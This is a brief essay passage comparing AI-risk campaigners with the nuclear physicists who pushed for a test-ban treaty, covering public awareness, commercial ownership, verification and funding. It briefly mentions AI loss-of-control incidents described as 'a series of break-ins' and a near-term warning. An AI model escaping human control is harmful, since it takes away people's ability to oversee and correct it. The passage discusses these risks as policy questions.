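AI campaigners have a harder task than the physicists did. The public had seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the worst loss of control of AI so far is a series of break-ins. Governments owned the bombs, but companies sell AI to people who like it and use it at work. Other countries could detect a nuclear test from far away, which made a treaty enforceable, while a data center training a model looks from outside like any other busy data center. The physicists also had their own salaries and standing, and didn't depend on one circle of donors.

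They also had more time than many AI researchers think is available now. The 1963 treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, whereas Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the next 6 to 12 months.
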